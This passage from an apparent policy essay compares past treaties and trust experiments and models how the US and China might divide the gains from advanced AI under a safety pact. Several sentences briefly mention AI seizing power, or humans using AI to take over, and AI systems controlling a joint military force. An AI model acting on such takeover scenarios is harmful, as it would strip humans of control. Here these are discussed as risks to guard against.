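Success in coal and steel did not automatically lead to further cooperation. The six member states signed a treaty in 1952 to put their armies under joint command, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. Cooperation resumed through trade, where governments had less to fear. The common market resulted at least as much from a bargain between countries that wanted to export manufactured goods and others that wanted to sell food as from the coal and steel treaty. They might have struck that bargain without the earlier treaty, though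 it was probably easier for officials and ministers who had already worked together. In 1959, when mines were producing more coal than they could sell, national ministers still refused to give the High Authority the emergency powers it requested.

A commercial dispute brought a fairness rule, equal pay for men and women, into the 1957 treaty. France already required equal pay, and its negotiators worried that foreign companies would undercut French ones by paying women less. Several governments then neglected the rule for years. In 1976, the European Court of Justice ruled in favour of Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian flight attendant, and held that workers could rely on the rule in national courts. As with the human rights clauses at Helsinki, people outside government gave force to words already in the text, but Defrenne also had a court whose rulings governments accepted.

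### Nuclear testing

In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth, and people in many countries demanded an end to testing. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The preamble included the aim of ending all tests "for all time".

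The treaty did much for public health. The United Nations committee that studies radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout has dropped by more than 90 per cent since its peak in 1963. France and China did not sign and carried out about seventy more atmospheric tests, the last in China in 1980. The other powers moved their tests underground, according to counts from the Arms Control Association.

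| Country | Tests, 1945–1962 | Tests, 1963 onwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 300 | 730 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| France | 6 | 204 |
| China | 0 | 45 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 550 | 1,506 |

The totals make the treaty look worse than it was, because the later period is much longer. Countries carried out 178 tests in 1962, when the two superpowers were making up for a pause in testing, and about 60 in 1964. Still, the treaty did not stop either superpower from developing new weapons.

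Public alarm faded quickly. In a 1984 article on American attitudes to nuclear weapons, the historian Paul Boyer cited polls in which 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1964. The treaty is one likely reason, since it banned the kind of testing that parents could connect with their children's milk. But relations between Washington and Moscow had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and civil rights had become a more prominent issue. The Vietnam War later drew many peace activists away, although the largest American deployments came after the 1964 poll.

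The bargaining over ratification more directly supports the claim that agreement on survival alone caps cooperation. To win over military leaders and doubtful senators, President Kennedy promised an active programme of underground tests. He therefore got the partial ban through the Senate by strengthening the programme that a full ban would have ended.

The treaty was also hard to broaden because any amendment needs the consent of all three original members. In January 1991, other members held a conference to turn the partial ban into a complete one, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and the treaty was not amended.

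Defenders of the 1963 treaty reply that a full ban was not achievable. Kennedy wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory because seismologists could not yet reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected that inspectors would spy and offered no more than three. The Senate approved the partial ban by 80 votes to 19, so it could have lost fourteen supporters and still passed. A full ban with only three inspections a year might well have lost more.

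This reply is strong for 1963 but weaker for the following decades. Seismology improved, and the partial ban could still have made a later full ban less likely by removing the public's main reason to demand one. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They came closer to a full ban in talks with Britain from 1977 to 1980, but weapons laboratories objected and relations broke down after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Nobody knows whether mass protest over fallout would have led to a full ban.

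Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996, more than thirty years after the partial ban. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. India refused to sign, partly because the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Restraint spread anyway, and North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025. The treaty set a stricter rule on the same danger as the partial ban, but it left India's complaint about unequal treatment unresolved.

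### What separates the cases

Voting rules explain part of the difference. The Montreal Protocol could take effect once eleven countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and no single member could block an adjustment. Any of 44 countries can keep the comprehensive test ban treaty out of force. But European governments needed unanimity for every new treaty and still went further than the members of either other agreement, so a veto matters most when a government that has one wants cooperation to stop.

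The outcome depended more on whether the first agreement left its strongest opponents a reason to keep resisting. Chemical companies that had switched to substitutes no longer needed CFCs, and some profited from faster cuts. European exporters gained customers as the common market grew. But weapons laboratories could continue most of their work underground after 1963, so they had as much reason as before to oppose a full ban.

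The remaining danger was also easier to see with ozone than with nuclear testing. The ozone hole returned every spring, and scientists could detect banned chemicals by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, although governments had reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Underground nuclear tests did not contaminate milk with strontium, and in 1963 foreign governments could not be sure of detecting them without inspections.

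Permanent institutions probably helped too. Ozone negotiators meet every year to discuss new assessments and a budget. The Partial Test Ban Treaty created no secretariat or regular meetings at which other governments could press for more. However, governments that already want further cooperation are more likely to create strong institutions, so the institutions may have mattered less than it seems.

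These agreements usually became fairer because one party could withhold something the others needed. China and India could have undone the cuts in CFCs by staying out. Belgium wanted support for its mines and France wanted protection for its employers before they would open their markets. India refused to sign the comprehensive test ban in 1996, but the nuclear powers would not meet its demands, and the treaty has still not entered into force. Trust may have made some of these bargains easier, but it did not replace leverage.

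An AI survival pact would resemble the test ban in that two great powers could block changes, and their armed forces and leading companies would want to continue whatever the pact still allowed. But its drafters could borrow from the ozone treaties by requiring regular scientific assessments and giving members a quick way to tighten limits. Supplying a substitute would be harder, because companies would need a safe way to make money from AI that was nearly as attractive as the dangerous one.

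Cooperation spread to new aims in two of these three cases, but the cases cannot show how often narrow agreements widen. Scholars return to them because their outcomes are well known, while many modest agreements get little attention after governments sign them. A fair estimate would have to include every narrow agreement from a given period, and researchers would still have to judge what would have happened without each one. The three cases also differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most.

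## Whether partial success saps the will to go further

We cannot observe what would have happened after 1963 without the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but experimenters can give similar people different starting points and compare what they do next. Some have tested whether small first steps help people cooperate when more is at stake, and others whether a modest measure weakens support for an ambitious one. These experiments studied volunteers rather than rival powers, so their results bear on the mechanisms behind the floor and ceiling claims, not on treaties themselves.

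### Raising the stakes slowly

Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015), in *One Step at a Time*, compared three ways of bringing a group up to a demanding task. They ran the experiment in Beijing in 2010 with 256 volunteers, mostly students, in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and chose whether to pay a fixed stake into a common pool. If all four paid, each got back double the stake. If anyone didn't pay, those who had paid lost their stake.

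Some groups played all twelve rounds at a stake of 14 points. Others played six rounds at 2 points and the remaining six at 14. In the gradual groups, the stake rose by 2 points a round until it reached 14 in the seventh. By the last round, 61 per cent of the gradual groups were cooperating fully, compared with 33 per cent of the groups whose stake jumped from 2 to 14 and 17 per cent of those that started at 14.

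Players' beliefs about one another explain much of the difference. A player who pays gains the stake if the other three also pay and loses it if they don't, so paying is worthwhile on average if the chance that all three will pay is above one half. That threshold is the same for a stake of 2 as for a stake of 14, but players were less likely to expect the others to pay when the stake was high. In the first round, about 60 per cent of players paid a stake of 14, while more than 90 per cent paid a stake of 2. If players decide independently, the chance that all four pay is 13 per cent when each pays 60 per cent of the time (0.6^4) and 66 per cent when each pays 90 per cent of the time (0.9^4). After one failure, groups rarely got all four players to pay in a later round.

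For six rounds, the groups whose stake would jump did about as well as the gradual groups. But when their stake rose from 2 to 14, fewer than half of those that had just succeeded did so again. A pact that requires little of its members for ten years might likewise do little to prepare them for a demanding one.

The study had only eighteen groups of each kind. The advantage of rising gradually over jumping narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the difference between jumping and starting high could easily be due to chance. Asher and colleagues also registered the study five years after running it, so the registration is not evidence that they planned their analysis in advance.

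Trust did not spread far beyond the original groups either. When the experimenters reshuffled everyone into new groups, 86 per cent of the players from gradual groups paid in the first round, compared with 74 per cent of the others. The difference disappeared almost at once, as the players from gradual groups found their new partners less reliable. Similarly, American and Chinese chip inspectors might come to trust each other without their countries' trade negotiators doing the same.

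Nobody in this game could profit by exploiting the others, because a player who held back while the rest contributed only missed a gain. A survival pact resembles this game only if both governments believe that an AI race would be disastrous even for the winner. If either thinks it could win safely, it will be tempted to cheat, as unreliable partners are in the simple model of small stakes.

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) studied a game that does include this temptation, with 684 students in Austria and Germany. A sender decided whether to trust a receiver, who could either return the trust or keep most of the gains. In the gradual version, the sender could choose low, medium or high trust, or none. In the all-or-nothing version, the sender could choose only high trust or none. After each round, the pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another, so a relationship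 lasted four rounds on average. Everyone knew that one receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust.

In the baseline game, the option of starting small made the pairs worse off. They scored 0.332 with the gradual option and 0.456 without it, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full cooperation). A sender who never trusts gets 24 points a round, or 96 over four rounds. High trust earns 56 a round with a reliable receiver, or 224 in total. With a receiver who cheats at once, it earns nothing in the first round and 24 in each of the next three, or 72 in total. High trust is worth the risk if the chance of a reliable partner is above (96 − 72) / (224 − 72), or about 16 per cent. The computers alone made that chance 12.5 per cent, so a few honest students were enough to raise it above the threshold. Most senders took the risk when they had no smaller option, but most of those who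 had one began with low trust and lost potential gains while they tested their partners.

Starting small raised joint gains only in the harshest version, where three of every eight receivers were computers that always cheated and senders gained less from successful trust. In that version, pairs scored 0.130 with the gradual option and 0.012 without it. The difference was not significant in two intermediate versions. Kartal and colleagues also noticed that receivers tended to return high trust less often in the gradual game, perhaps because frequent testing made them feel distrusted. Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues had earlier reported mixed results from a similar comparison in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (2008).

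Washington and Beijing are probably closer to the harshest version, so small steps may suit them better than allies. But even in that version, starting small achieved only 13 per cent of the possible gains. Both experiments also raised the stakes within a single task, so they offer evidence about deepening cooperation on one problem, but they don't show that it makes people more willing to take up another.

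### Settling for the milder measure

Three behavioural scientists tested the opposite worry in six experiments. They asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some respondents could also choose a milder policy, which would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. They could choose both, but many who might have supported the tax chose only the milder policy. The table shows the percentage who supported the tax in four comparisons.

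| Comparison | Tax alone, or asked about first | Milder policy also offered, or asked about first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carbon tax and green energy plan | 70 | 55 |
| Carbon tax described as costly, and green energy plan | 45 | 26 |
| Carbon tax described as costly, and pension plan | 44 | 44 |
| Carbon tax and green energy plan, graduates of a policy school | 76 | 59 |

When the scientists repeated the first comparison with about twice as many people, support fell from 72 to 63 per cent, a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

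The pension comparison matters most for a survival pact. Offering to enrol workers in a pension plan did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so respondents were letting a mild remedy replace a strong one for the same problem, not just avoiding a choice of two policies. A loose limit on AI training might therefore weaken support for a strict limit without weakening support for sharing AI profits. That would change if leaders announced that they had "dealt with AI" and voters came to see extinction and unemployment as one problem. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry that a weak pact will stay weak than that a pact limited to survival will not expand to other issues.

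Giving respondents simple information removed the effect. In the last experiment, 70 per cent supported the tax when they were asked about it first, and 60 per cent when they were asked about the green energy plan first. Among those asked about the plan first, support for the tax returned to 72 per cent when they also read how little the plan would reduce emissions, and to 73 per cent when they read that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the plan. Negotiators could likewise publish how much danger a modest limit would leave and explain how the benefits of a stricter one could make up for its burdens. They could also discuss the stricter limit first, since asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the plan.

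People's own efforts can have a similar effect. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and asked a random selection to report how they had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Those asked were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more. Werfel's explanation is that people who think about their own contribution may feel that society has made enough progress.

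*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found the same pattern in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research, the survey covered 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Reading about the importance of individual action lowered support for climate policy in agriculture but was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policies.

However, *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. It reduced support only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. If the same is true of AI, public support for a workers' fund might be more likely to last after a survival pact if companies paid for the fund than if households did.

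Many other researchers have asked whether one environmental act encourages or replaces another. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of such studies on a scale where 0.2 counts as a small effect. Getting people to do one green thing had an effect of 0.17 on their intention to do another, −0.03 on what they did and −0.01 on their support for policy. *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) updated the analysis of intentions and behaviour with 38 studies and 26,613 people, and put the effect on behaviour at 0.01, with a 95 per cent probability that it lies between −0.13 and 0.16.

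On average, then, doing one good act has little effect on whether people do another, but this average can hide opposite reactions. Some people begin to see themselves as environmentalists and do more, while others feel they have done their share. Geiger and colleagues found that one act was most likely to encourage another when campaigners explained why the first mattered and left people a choice. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small acts as steps towards a larger goal. Describing a pact as a first stage would follow this advice, but governments could keep describing it that way for decades without going further.

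The effect in the carbon tax experiments was larger than these averages, about 0.3 when the scientists pooled them. This is probably because respondents were choosing between policies for the same problem, while much of the other research concerns private habits such as recycling. A survival pact is also a public policy, so the tax experiments are the closer comparison. But the respondents made hypothetical choices in a single sitting, and people who had lived under a successful pact for several years might react differently.

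### Fear of extinction and concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested some critics' claim that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with.

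This is good evidence that the public can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. But the participants read about a danger, not about an agreement that had brought it under control, and those who think agreement on survival caps cooperation worry mainly about the relief that follows an agreement. A closer test would be to tell some participants that Washington and Beijing had signed a safety pact, then ask all participants how strongly they support compensation for displaced workers.

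Political effort, money and negotiating time are also more limited than concern. Somebody can be extremely worried about both extinction and unemployment, but a delegation that spends eight days of a ten-day meeting on chip inspections has only two left for everything else. A foundation cannot spend the same grant twice, and a legislator's staff can draft only so many bills.

But these budgets can grow. Suppose governments would have spent ten days a year negotiating about AI, half of them on fairness. If fear of extinction persuades them to spend thirty days, and only a quarter of that time goes to fairness, fairness gets 7.5 days instead of 5. If the total stays at ten days and fairness still gets a quarter, it gets 2.5. Researchers would have to follow agendas, budgets and bills over several years to find out which is more realistic.

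A newer study offers closer but still indirect evidence about effort. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The study measured reactions to messages, not donations, votes or months of campaigning. But if Trippenbach and colleagues are right, a pact that also protected workers might more easily attract the public support needed for survival.

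### From volunteers to governments

The findings on gradual trust follow from models of players who calculate their own advantage, so they may apply to governments better than the findings on crowding out do. But the Beijing volunteers earned about $3 each and could not spy on their partners. The experimenters also set the stakes, so no player could veto the increase from 2 points to 4. In a pact that needed unanimous consent, a reluctant government could block every step.

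Both voters and officials can make governments complacent. More than half of the policy school graduates in the carbon tax research said they had held jobs where they influenced policy, and the effect appeared among them too. So experience in government does not seem to keep people from settling for the milder measure.

Governments and companies can also crowd out stronger measures on purpose. A company that fears a strict law may support a weak one because it hopes legislators will then move on. The weapons laboratories that opposed a full test ban after 1963 could do so without believing that the partial ban had solved the problem. Telling such organisations how little a measure achieves would not change their minds, because they may prefer it for that reason.

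Accurate information could still help voters and officials who want to go further. In the experiments, neutral researchers explained how little the green energy plan would do. An AI pact could give that job to expert panels like those of the ozone treaties.

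## Whether the division of gains can wait until AI is safe

A survival pact postpones the question of who gets the wealth and power that advanced AI may produce. The delay may do no harm, but if one side is much stronger by the time talks resume, it may amount to letting that side decide.

### The argument for waiting

Supporters of waiting argue that governments should agree on safety now and leave the division of gains until AI is safe. They reason that a catastrophe would make every share worthless, that adding disputed issues can make a safety deal fail, and that later generations will judge shares better than people can today.

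A share of the gains from AI is worth having only if people survive. That doesn't mean the division of gains has to wait, since one agreement could cover both. Two people who buy an old house together must stop it from collapsing before they can enjoy it, but they would be unwise to finish the repairs before deciding who owns it.

Current diplomacy somewhat supports the premise about disputed issues. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks, while India and many countries in the Global South focus on who has access to frontier models. Negotiators who insisted on settling both issues together might lose the agreement already forming on catastrophic risks.

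But terms on sharing can also make a safety deal easier to reach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that a share in AI resources could persuade countries far from the frontier to sign. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a state has a stronger self-interested case for a moratorium on superintelligence when the winner of a race would gain a smaller advantage over the others. If both powers promised to share their gains, they would reduce that advantage.

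The acceptable risk to the safety deal depends on what the extra terms would achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of survival is 90 per cent with a pact and 70 per cent without one, and that adding terms on how to divide the gains cuts the chance of a pact from 60 to 50 per cent. The overall chance of survival then falls from 82 to 80 per cent. The terms are worth adding if they make a future under the pact more than about 4.4 per cent better. If they cut the chance of a pact to 30 per cent, they would have to make that future about 22 per cent better.

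### Security first, then reflection

Toby Ord's strategy for humanity gives the fullest reason to leave the division of gains to later generations. He described its three phases in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Humanity first reaches existential security, which his book defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). People then work out, in a long reflection, what the best future would be. They try to bring it about only after that. Ord compares this to putting out a fire and installing sprinklers before working out how best to use our resources.

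Waiting has some merit. If governments had divided the world's future wealth in 1900, they would probably have left most of it to a few colonial empires.

But the reflection may be a long way off. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry, collects suggestions that it could last from centuries to millions of years, and existential security has to come first. Ord calculates that with a constant risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A ten-year limit on training runs is a small part of reaching existential security, and people will divide a great deal of wealth and power before humanity reaches it.

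Critics cited in the same entry add that removing nearly all existential risk would require irreversible decisions about global governance and space, the same decisions the long reflection is supposed to consider. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an essay on whether later generations could end a terrible future, says that people living in one would probably lack the ability or motivation to reflect on it carefully.

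Ord shares some of these worries. He told Wiblin and Koehler that people are not yet fighting fiercely over the ideal future but might once they realise they could create it, which is a reason to start the discussion early. He also counts a small group permanently oppressing everyone else as an existential catastrophe, so his first phase has to prevent that too. Under his sequence, governments can postpone choosing the best division, but they cannot risk one so unequal that nobody could ever correct it.

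### Once the leader is known

The argument for waiting also assumes that the division will still be open when wiser people consider it. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress. A government would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of everything than a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has that incentive to share.

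They also warn that people may use AI to seize power before AI could seize power itself, because a takeover is easier when the AI is helping humans who already have some power. Somebody might therefore use force to decide who gets what while governments are still working on safety.

Forethought compares the present uncertainty to the "veil of ignorance", the idea that people would choose fairer rules if they did not know what position they would occupy. But the veil is only partial here, because the United States and China know roughly how strong they are, and states and workers without frontier AI already know they will not win the race.

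A leader might still have reasons to share. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a winner could offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits, and leave them alone, if they agreed not to build dangerous systems. But on this view the winner could also stop rival programmes by force, so it would share the benefits only if it preferred that to using force.

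The race may also have no outright winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a small lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a country that was falling behind could resort to sabotage. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models will remain about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a lead of that size is not decisive, the weaker power will still have leverage later and will lose less by waiting.

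### What each side gains from an early deal

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the race does have an outright winner. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both governments have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. On this scale, 1 unit scores 0, 10 units score 1 and 10,000 units score 4.

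At even odds, racing has an average score of (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth 4*p* to it. An equal split gives it 5,000 units, which score about 3.70, so it prefers the split to racing only if *p* is below about 0.925 (3.70/4). Above that, it would insist on a larger share, which reaches about 91 per cent of the total when *p* is 0.99.

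But a leader that would accept an equal split may still be able to demand more. The Nash bargaining solution is a standard way to estimate what two sides would agree on. It selects the division that gives the largest product when the two sides' gains over having no deal are multiplied together. It assumes that the sides are equally patient and skilful, and differ only in what they want and what they would have without a deal.

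Suppose the weaker side has a one-in-ten chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.4 to it and 3.6 to the leader. Compared with racing, an equal split would gain the weaker side about 3.30 and the leader about 0.10, for a product of 0.33. If the weaker side gets 1,150 units and the leader 8,850, the gains are about 2.66 and 0.35, and the product rises to 0.92, which is close to the maximum. We calculated the last column of the table ourselves from Forethought's assumptions, since the paper does not use Nash bargaining.

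| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Units left after both sides get their minimum | Weaker side's share under Nash bargaining |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 | about 1,150 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 | about 620 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 | about 150 |

The weaker side's share stays close to its chance of winning, so waiting does not lower the share it can expect on average, but it does turn a certain share into a gamble. If two evenly matched powers strike a deal today, each gets 5,000 units. If they wait until one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and either is equally likely to be the one ahead, each has an even chance of getting 1,150 or 8,850. That gamble is worth about as much to each power as a guaranteed 3,190. If they wait until one has won, the gamble is worth only 100. On these assumptions, a short delay removes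 some of the deal's value to each power, and waiting until the race is over removes nearly all of it.

Forethought proves that the expected total gain from a deal shrinks over time, whatever the current odds. At odds of 80–20, about 8,410 units are left after both sides get their minimum. If the odds are equally likely to move to 70–30 or 90–10, the average amount left falls to about 7,680.

But the leader has much less reason to hurry. By our calculation under Nash bargaining, waiting for that shift reduces the value of the weaker side's share by about 12 per cent and the value of the leader's by about half of 1 per cent. Forethought answers that the weaker side can offer the leader a little extra to sign early.

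Governments could also make early deals that depend on how large the total wealth turns out to be. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will get 100 units each if the total is large and 10 each if it is small, with even odds. Bob is cautious and Annie is not, so he promises her 30 units if the total is large, and she promises him 8 if it is small. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. For Bob, it raises the value of the gamble from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to a guaranteed 35.5. A cautious government could likewise promise away part of a huge windfall in return for help if AI produced less wealth than hoped.

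### How far the example can be trusted

The two governments in the example agree on the odds, but real governments might both be overconfident. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each needs about 1,580 units to prefer a deal, and there is plenty for both. If each thinks it has a 95 per cent chance, each needs about 6,310, so no division would satisfy both. Milder overconfidence could still delay a deal, because if each government considers itself the leader, each will demand the leader's share.

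The result depends more on aversion to risk. A government that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between 5,000 guaranteed units and an even chance of 10,000, so it would gain nothing from an early deal. In an intermediate case, where four times the resources are twice as good, a race at even odds is worth about 2,550 guaranteed units, and the leader rejects an equal split once its chance of winning exceeds about 70 per cent. Ordinary national interests may be close to Forethought's assumption, since a country that is already immensely rich has little use for more. But a government that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value every unit equally.

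An early deal is still attractive if the race may have no outright winner. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that neither side can dominate and each ends up with 5,000 units. If the two sides are otherwise equally likely to win, racing is worth about as much to each as 710 guaranteed units, far less than the 5,000 from an equal split.

Logarithmic utility also gives some support to waiting, because it implies that a winner loses little welfare by giving away a small share of its gains. A winner that cared one tenth as much about the loser's welfare as about its own would voluntarily give away about 9 per cent of its winnings, not much less than the weaker side could bargain for with a one-in-ten chance of winning. But nobody knows today who would control the winning side or whether they would care about the loser at all.

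### Making the winner keep its promise

An early deal on dividing the gains achieves little if the winner can ignore it. States usually keep agreements partly to protect their reputations and avoid sanctions, but Forethought acknowledges that neither concern would matter to a government about to gain power over everyone else. Russia broke its Helsinki promises to respect other states' frontiers when it had much less to gain.

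A deal does not have to be perfectly reliable to be worth signing. Suppose a government's chance of winning would fall from one half to one tenth if it kept to an equal split and the other side cheated. On Forethought's numbers, it should still sign if it thinks the other side is at least about 49 per cent likely to keep the deal. Two rivals with a long history of mistrust might not have even that much confidence in each other.

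Both powers could enforce the deal by growing in proportion to each other and retaliating against small violations before either gains a decisive lead. This works only if each can observe what the other is building, no single violation would be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The 1972 treaty on missile defence followed similar logic by keeping each superpower vulnerable to the other. But a country might be able to develop the decisive technology in secret.

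Forethought also suggests using AI to enforce the terms. Each government could install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the deal, or the two could build a joint military force controlled by AI systems that both had inspected. They could also merge some functions, as European countries did with trade policy, so that neither side could easily manage alone. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination could work, but concedes that human leaders might find the most promising methods too strange and untested.

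Enforcement by AI also creates a timing problem. Neither power should hand an army to an AI system before knowing how to make such systems safe, but the race may be over by the time anyone knows. The powers would have to sign an agreement while still unsure who would win, and rely on weaker methods of enforcement until AI enforcement was ready.

### Deciding before one is wise enough

Early deals also require people to make enormous decisions before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought worries that some people will later realise their reasoning was poor even given what they could have known. Societies stop children from taking on debt or signing long-term employment contracts for this reason. This differs from the regret people may feel about buying insurance when nothing goes wrong, which doesn't make the purchase a mistake.

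In the 1990s, Russia's government gave all citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with share markets, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country might similarly sell its claim on future AI wealth to pay this year's debts.

Governments could reduce this danger by dividing only what they expect to use in the next twenty years and renegotiating near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

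Staged renegotiation rewards whoever is ahead at renewal. Two powers with equal chances of winning might agree on equal shares. If one power's chance has risen to 90 per cent by the time they renegotiate, our calculation suggests that the other's share of everything still undivided will fall from 50 to about 11.5 per cent. Both would foresee this, so they might race to be ahead on the renewal date, and the original deal could collapse.

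A survival pact faces the same problem when its limits end. Finke points out that if developers know when a limit on training will expire, they can prepare to expand before it does. A pact could slow the race and keep the question of how to divide the gains open for longer, but one side might still pull ahead under the limit through better data and algorithms.

The deadline "until AI is safe" is itself open to dispute. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would loosen the limit, regardless of the condition's purpose, and others may try to keep the limit after AI has become safe. Governments may also disagree about which dangers count. Some may give more weight to unemployment and others to rogue AI.

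### Caps, expiry dates and grounds for voiding

Forethought proposes several safeguards against unwise deals, most of them designed for private individuals. One is a cap on how much anyone could give away. If nobody could commit more than 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources, even the worst deal would leave them with 90 per cent. Two governments could also use a cap, by dividing only a fixed fraction of future resources now and leaving the rest for later talks.

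Expiry dates limit how long a bad deal can last, but the two sides have to negotiate again when the deal expires. Expiry dates suit terms that neither side is likely to fight over, such as rules for a resource that nobody can use yet.

The parties could also agree in advance on grounds for voiding the deal. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, and from some grossly unfair ones, but poor judgement alone is usually not enough. Forethought would allow broader grounds, such as one side having seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known at the time. Such mistakes are hard to distinguish from ordinary regret at having lost. A government that pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim that it had misjudged the terms, so these grounds could remove the insurance that made the deal worth signing. Forethought suggests that AI could help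 judges weigh such claims fairly, but both sides would have to trust the same system.

### Settling a minimum share or a procedure now

Governments could settle part of the division now by guaranteeing the loser a minimum share, and leave the rest for later. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes one such proposal, a "Windfall Trust" for all living people that would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI towards globally beneficial outcomes.

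Forethought's numbers show how valuable a modest minimum could be to two rival powers. The figures below are again our own calculation.

| Share guaranteed to the loser | What the arrangement is worth to each side at even odds | Leader prefers it to racing if its chance of winning is below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | – |
| 1% | 995 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 92.5% |

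A 10 per cent minimum gives each side more than half the value of an equal split, because it removes the worst outcome. A leader that would reject an equal split would still accept it, and it requires much less agreement about what is fair. The winner would also gain less by breaking its promise than under an equal split, though it still could.

The parties could also agree on a procedure. In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that they could settle only general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. This avoids locking in today's mistakes, but its fairness depends on who appoints those people. If the winner does, general principles will protect the loser less than a fixed percentage would.

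The commenter OscarD proposed that the United States and China build a joint superintelligence and agree on how it should reflect on moral questions. Each government might expect careful reflection to favour its own values, so both could sign without giving up their beliefs. This would also avoid a future divided between two armed camps. But everything would depend on a single system, and a flaw in it could be permanent. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate at all, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until experts broadly agree on how to do so safely. Promising a minimum share of the gains is compatible with his priority, because governments could do so without building anything.

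Drafters could also forbid anyone to raise the training limit until the parties had agreed how to divide the gains. This would give the weaker side leverage when it most needed it. But Finke thinks a condition for loosening a limit should above all accurately reflect whether the danger has passed, and a dispute over money would not. A government eager for the benefits of AI might also withdraw rather than wait, and the notice period Finke recommends is only four months.

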